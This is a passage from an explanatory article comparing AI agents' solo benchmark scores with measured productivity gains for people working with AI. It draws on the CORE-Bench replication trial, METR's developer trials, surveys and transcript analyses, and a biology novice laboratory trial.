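In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, passed 2.5% of the projects. When Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it reported a score of 41.3%, compared with about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. If every project took 20 steps, the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% would require the chance of getting each step right to go from 83% to 96%, which would cut the error rate per step to about a quarter of what it was.

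The first pass rates said little about which agents were better, because they corresponded to between two and six successful projects. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also showed evaluators pairs of AI drafts and asked which was closer to something a client would accept. If both were already acceptable, the evaluators chose the better one. The researchers converted these choices into Elo scores, on which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning and the human professionals score 1,000. They also added up the value of the projects that each agent completed:

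| Agent | Pass rate | Elo score | Value of completed projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | 509 | $1,720 |
| Grok 4 | 2.1% | 468 | $858 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | 441 | $1,280 |
| GPT-5 | 1.7% | 436 | $1,180 |
| ChatGPT agent | 1.3% | 454 | $520 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8% | 411 | $210 |

ChatGPT agent came fifth by pass rate but third by Elo score, so its failed drafts tended to be closer to acceptable than those of some agents that passed more often. Grok 4 passed as many projects as Sonnet 4.5, but the projects it passed were worth a third less. Newer models generally had higher Elo scores than older ones, a trend that is easy to miss in the pass rates because all the models failed almost every project.

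The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time about whether a draft passed, but only 56.9% of the time about the pairs. Agreement on passes was high partly because nearly every draft failed. Most disagreements about pairs involved a tie, and evaluators rarely made opposite choices.

An Elo score still doesn't measure how much work a draft needs. Manus's 98-point lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro means evaluators would prefer its draft about 64% of the time, but the preferred draft might need an hour of repair or a full redo. In one failure, an agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. A slightly better eight-second video would win the comparison but save the client almost no work.

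### Which score suits which forecast

To forecast when agents can take over whole tasks without anyone checking the results, a lab needs a strict pass rate that reflects the standards of the people who will use the work. Partial credit would make an agent look ready too early. In the 20-step example, generation 3 completes 40% of the steps before its first error, but 88% of its finished results are wrong. For 95% of results to be right, the agent can make an error on only about one step in 400. If the error rate keeps halving, generation 8 will be the first to reach that rate.

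Current agents still can't meet some standards. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, although two lead its general index of AI capabilities.

To forecast when drafts will start to help researchers, a lab needs to know how much work is left after each draft, including review. If review takes a fifth of the time the task would take without AI, and only wrong steps need redoing, even generation 1 saves 40% of a researcher's time, although almost none of its drafts pass. If any error ruins the draft, drafts don't save time until generation 4. The pass rates are the same in both cases, so the lab can't use them to tell which forecast is right.

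A pilot study in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) measures working time directly. METR randomly gave people either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5 and asked them to speed up a program that trains AI models. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. No group worked without AI, so the pilot doesn't show how much time either model saves over unaided work.

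## What agent scores have predicted about people working with AI

Unlike METR's pilot, a few studies include people working without AI, so the uplift they measured can be compared with the scores agents earn alone. People using AI finished in half the time in one study and took a fifth longer in another.

### Near-perfect scores and a factor of two

CORE-Bench is the benchmark most closely matched to a human trial, a small one by Nadgir and colleagues. The agent in that trial ran GPT-5.4 at its extra-high reasoning setting in the Codex CLI scaffold. Working alone, it had passed 97.4% of the 39 tasks in the corrected benchmark and all 19 tasks in a second set drawn mostly from engineering and physics.

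For the trial, the researchers chose ten papers that had won awards at machine learning conferences and ten from the social sciences, and picked one published result from each as a target. One target was how much a message lowered support for the treaty banning nuclear weapons (19.2 percentage points).

Five people with master's degrees in data science each worked on ten papers, five with the agent and five without. At least one person tried each paper in each condition. Each of the 50 sessions had a three-hour limit. People working alone could search the web but could not use AI, including the summaries above Google's search results. In the assisted sessions, the agent received a standard request and worked by itself, but it was told to ask for help if it failed to fix the same error after two or three attempts.

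Some papers are harder than others and some people are faster, so Nadgir and colleagues fitted a model with a separate term for each paper and each person:

log(duration) = α + β × (no agent) + paper + person + error

Here "no agent" is 1 for an unaided session and 0 for an assisted one. The estimate of β was 0.7485, so working alone took e^0.7485 ≈ 2.11 times as long as working with the agent. With only five participants, the 95% interval is wide, roughly 1.6 to 2.8.

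The agent finished 19 of the 25 assisted sessions with no help beyond setup. In the other six, a person's help ranged from a small suggestion to redirecting the agent after a major error. No assisted session reached the three-hour limit, but five of the 25 unaided ones did, and the model counts those five as finished at three hours. If each would have taken six hours, the ratio would be about 2.4.

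A pass rate doesn't measure how long the agent takes, or how long a person spends starting it and reading its answer, so even an agent that almost never fails may not save nearly all of a researcher's time. The assisted sessions took 47% of the unaided time, a speedup of 2.11. If the agent failed as rarely on these papers as on the benchmark, redoing its failures from scratch would account for less than three of those 47 percentage points, and a perfect agent working at the same pace would raise the speedup only to about 2.2.

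Both kinds of session probably also include waiting that no agent can shorten, such as downloading files and running the paper's code. Suppose an unaided session takes 100 minutes, including 30 minutes of waiting. The assisted session takes 47 minutes, including the same 30 minutes of waiting, so the agent has done 70 minutes of work in 17 minutes.

The factor of 2.11 also compares session lengths, and a person may be busy for only part of a session. The researcher could have done other work during the 19 sessions that the agent completed alone. The saving might be much larger if measured in hours of attention.

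The papers were less tidy than those in the benchmark, which includes only papers whose code someone had already run successfully. Earlier replicators had not perfectly reproduced two of the social science papers. Participants reported at least one substantial obstacle in 11 of the 25 assisted sessions, and said that a person had to step in for 10 of the 30 obstacles they listed. At least one attempt matched the published figure for 18 of the 20 papers.

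The five participants co-wrote the study and knew when they were using the agent, so they may have unintentionally worked harder in the condition where they expected better results. The researchers had no verified results to check the answers against, so the trial can't show whether people were right more often with the agent or only faster. The trial also included only papers that needed less than 45 minutes of computing, which rules out a lot of machine learning research.

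The trial used only one agent, which is its biggest limitation for predicting uplift from scores. An agent that passed 80% of the benchmark might have saved almost as much time, or none at all.

### Developers who took longer with AI

An earlier trial had the opposite result. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR (2025) paid 16 developers $150 an hour to work on 246 real issues, which took about two hours each. The developers had contributed to their projects for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI on each issue. When they could, they mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent.

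Models of that generation passed roughly half of SWE-bench Verified by themselves. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, while economics experts forecast a cut of 39% and machine learning experts 38%. The developers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI, but afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%.

In screen recordings, developers using AI spent about 9% of their time reviewing or cleaning up its output and 4% waiting for it. Work with AI took 119% of the unaided time, and even without the reviewing and waiting, the rest of the work, which included writing prompts, still took about 104%. Developers also accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code.

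Becker and colleagues found evidence that the developers' expertise contributed to the slowdown. It was larger on issues they knew well, and the developers said the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about their projects. The projects averaged over a million lines of code and had strict standards. METR later found in its code-review studies that automated tests don't fully cover such standards.

Participants in the CORE-Bench trial had read at most the abstract of each paper, so working alone was slow, and they could check the agent's answer against a published number. The METR developers could do the work quickly themselves, and the code they had to check was hard to judge. The break-even rule for a draft, w > (M + R)/H, predicts this difference because R/H is small in the first case and large in the second. But the models were about a year apart, so nobody can say how much of the difference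 comes from better agents.

The 19% is an average, so it doesn't show how often AI helped. Lijo calculated from METR's public data that AI could have helped on as few as 2.6% of issues or as many as 82.1%. The range is wide because developers did each issue only once, with or without AI, so the time it would have taken the other way is unknown. Suppose two issues take 50 and 110 minutes without AI, and two similar ones take 60 and 120 minutes with it. AI may have added ten minutes to each issue and helped with neither, or it may have lengthened a 50-minute issue to 120 minutes and cut a 110-minute issue to 60, helping with half of them.

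The size of the slowdown also depends on the choice of average. AI made the typical issue take 19% longer, but it added 24% to the total hours. The second figure rises to 34% without a correction for the issues on which developers could use AI, which happened to be somewhat longer. Lijo also recalculated the interval for the 19% figure with a method suited to small groups. It runs from 0.2% less time to 41.6% more, which just includes no effect.

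Some of the extra work came after the developers had submitted their code. Lijo found that they spent an average of 14.9 minutes on fixes after review when they could use AI, compared with 9.7 minutes when they couldn't. The difference could be due to chance, but a trial that only measured time up to submission would not have recorded it.

### A second trial that developers avoided

METR (2026) started a new trial in August 2025 with newer tools and a larger group. It covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part before. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

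Agents' solo scores had also risen over the same period, so scores and measured uplift moved in the same direction. The best published result on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9%. But METR considers its new estimates very weak evidence. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason.

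The tasks a developer holds back can greatly change how much time AI appears to save. Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks that AI shortens by 5%, and one task that takes 20 hours by hand but two hours with AI. If the developer submits only the first ten, AI appears to cut the total from 20 hours to 19. With the eleventh task included, it cuts the total from 40 hours to 21.

The lower pay of $50 an hour probably made the selection worse. Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they had to work without AI, and one finished none of them. Others ran several agents at once or worked on something else while an agent was busy, and found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the trial method "now unreliable" but says the newer data suggest a material speedup.

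As agents get better at working alone, fewer people will agree to work without them. This makes it harder to connect scores with uplift, because the comparison group shrinks just as the scores become interesting. METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments and fixed tasks that developers cannot choose. It is also considering assigning each developer to work either always with AI or always without it, which would stop people from holding back tasks but would probably drive away even more volunteers.

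### Reported speed and reported value

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, students and managers, about their use of AI between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much AI multiplied the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question. For one of these estimates, METR asked how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, a team would have to hire as a replacement.

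People may have answered both kinds of question honestly. METR (2026) explains the gap by task substitution, which means that people do different work once AI makes some of it cheaper. Suppose an engineer spends four hours a day writing documents and four hours writing code changes, and each document or change takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a code change. The engineer still divides the day evenly, and now finishes four documents and eight changes. There are three ways to measure the uplift:

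- **On the old tasks.** Four documents and four changes used to take eight hours and now take six, an uplift of 8/6, or 1.33.
- **On the new tasks.** Four documents and eight changes take eight hours and would have taken 12 without AI, an uplift of 12/8, or 1.5.
- **In value.** If the value of a day's work is √(documents × changes), it rises from 4 to 5.66, an uplift of 1.41.

The gaps between the three measures of uplift widen as AI gets faster at one kind of work. If a code change takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, the uplift is 1.67 on the old tasks, 2.24 in value and 3 on the new tasks. An engineer could then correctly report working three times as fast while producing only 2.24 times as much value. The survey medians follow a similar pattern.

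METR shows that uplift in value lies between the other two measures if people know how much AI helps them and divide their time to get the most value. In practice, people may do neither. They may also spend hours on what METR calls "Cadillac tasks", which they take on only because AI has made them easier. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard that is pleasant to have but makes little difference to the project. A benchmark could contain many such tasks, and if an agent passed them all, its score would overstate how much it adds to research.

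There are good reasons to doubt the survey's numbers. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. Respondents put their uplift in value for March 2025 at 1.3, although METR was measuring a slowdown among experienced developers around the same time. Seven people answered 10 or more to at least two of the value questions. METR could look at the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change.

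METR's staff reported the smallest gains of any group. They may have been more realistic because they knew about the earlier trial, or they may have overcorrected. The median respondent expected the uplift in value to rise from 2 in 2026 to 2.5 in 2027. METR wants to repeat the survey with the same people to check that forecast against what they report later.

### Estimates from logs and code counts

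METR (2026) used records of people's work instead of their impressions. It collected 5,305 transcripts from seven of its technical staff, who had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026. An AI judge estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful output by hand. METR divided this estimate by the time each person had spent on the sessions, counting every ten-minute period in which they typed at least one message.

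The resulting factors ranged from about 1.5 to 13 across the seven people. METR treats each as a soft upper limit on how much faster that person works. Most of the judge's estimates were higher than the estimates people gave for the same work, though METR had only 34 such estimates to compare. People had also chosen which tasks to give to an agent. In the one case where METR checked, about 47% of the estimated time was for work the person would not have done without AI. Giving that work no value would reduce a factor of 4 to about 2.1.

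The judge also counted failed work as zero minutes, as a pass/fail benchmark would. If a user rejected an analysis that an agent had spent an afternoon on, the user's time counted against the agent, but any idea the user took from the analysis did not count in its favour. This lowers the estimate, though METR believes the errors in the other direction are larger.

A large speedup on coding also produces a smaller speedup over a whole working day. Someone who spends four hours coding at a speedup of 4 and four hours in meetings does work that would have taken 20 hours without AI, an uplift of 2.5 on the tasks they do now. If they also split their time evenly before AI, their old tasks would take five hours instead of eight, an uplift of 1.6.

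The person with the highest factor kept more than two agents running at once on average, while the others mostly ran one at a time. A benchmark that tests one agent on one task can't measure how many agents a researcher can supervise. METR suggests checking the method against a randomised trial to see whether the factor predicts measured uplift.

Anthropic has reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. In METR's simple model of value, eight times as many code changes and the same number of documents would be worth √8, or 2.8, times as much. But some of the added code may just be longer code, since developers in the early-2025 trial wrote 47% more lines per hour of expected work when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code has grown in the same way, the uplift falls to √(8/1.47), or 2.3, and it would be lower still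 if much of the new code is for Cadillac tasks. In April 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its overall progress by well under a factor of two.

### A laboratory trial with several scores

Researchers who run human trials also have to decide what counts as success. In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, had 153 people with little laboratory experience attempt a series of biology tasks over up to 39 four-hour sessions. They randomly assigned participants to have access to either the internet alone or both the internet and AI models. The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a type of virus used in gene therapy.

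AI models had already outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. In the laboratory, the results depended on how finely Hong and colleagues divided the work:

| Measure | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Single steps on which the group was ahead | 21 of 22 | 1 of 22 |

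The first row represents four people with AI and five without, so it is weak evidence either way. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The cell-growing result was close to statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider (79.7% versus 62.5%) and significant. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They conclude that counting steps can reveal effects that don't show up in a pass/fail result.

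The count of 21 out of 22 is weaker evidence than it appears. Someone who reaches the sixth step of a task has already completed the first five, so a group that gets ahead early will tend to stay ahead. The one exception was the final step of the DNA task, where the group with AI fell behind.

The extra steps are progress towards a working result if the novices could have finished with a few more weeks, but worth little if they were stuck on something AI could not help with. A biosecurity expert worried about misuse would need to know which was true, and the trial ended too soon to tell.

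In the logs for the DNA task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, which may help explain why models with good test scores helped people so little. An expert might have spotted these mistakes. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than people without it, but they asked for the right ones about as often. Another possible reason is that experts write benchmark questions in technical language, while novices have to work out what to ask. Newer models and more practised users might do better.

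### The comparison that is missing

Few studies report both how AI performs alone and how people perform with it:

| Trial | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing papers, 2026 | 97.4% on CORE-Bench | Unaided sessions took 2.11 times as long |
| Experienced developers, early 2025 | About half of SWE-bench Verified | 19% more time |
| Developers, from August 2025 | Up to 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified | 18% less time for returning developers and 4% less for new ones, both unreliable |
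| Biology novices, mid-2025 | Better than experts on written tests | No clear change in completing the core tasks |

The tasks, people, models and measures of success all change from row to row, and in most rows the score comes from different tasks than the ones people did. Readers therefore can't use these results to estimate how much uplift to expect from another ten points on a benchmark.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that it is unclear how directly benchmark results translate into productivity. They add that there is little data on how often human reviewers miss errors introduced by AI. A LessWrong post, *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, argues that good data on teams of people and AI does not yet exist, and that knowing how the abilities of such teams relate to those of AI alone would be very useful for forecasting.

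No published study appears to have scored the same drafts by pass/fail, partial credit and repair time, then compared each score with measured uplift. It is therefore unknown which score predicts uplift best. METR's review of 296 code drafts provides some of the data needed for this comparison, but nobody timed the repairs or measured how much faster the maintainers would have worked with those drafts than without them.

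A study could fill this gap by adding two small steps to a randomised test of repair time. Before handing the drafts to researchers, the evaluators would run the pass/fail tests and mark each draft against a rubric. They could then see which score best predicted the time people saved, for single drafts and for whole agents.

The study would need several agents, because a worthless score would have a one-in-two chance of ranking two agents correctly. The chance falls to one in six with three agents and one in 120 with five. The agents would also need to differ in how they fail, as OpenCode and CORE-Agent did on CORE-Bench. If the agent with the highest pass rate also left the least repair work, all three scores would give the same ranking, and the study couldn't show which score to trust when their rankings differ.
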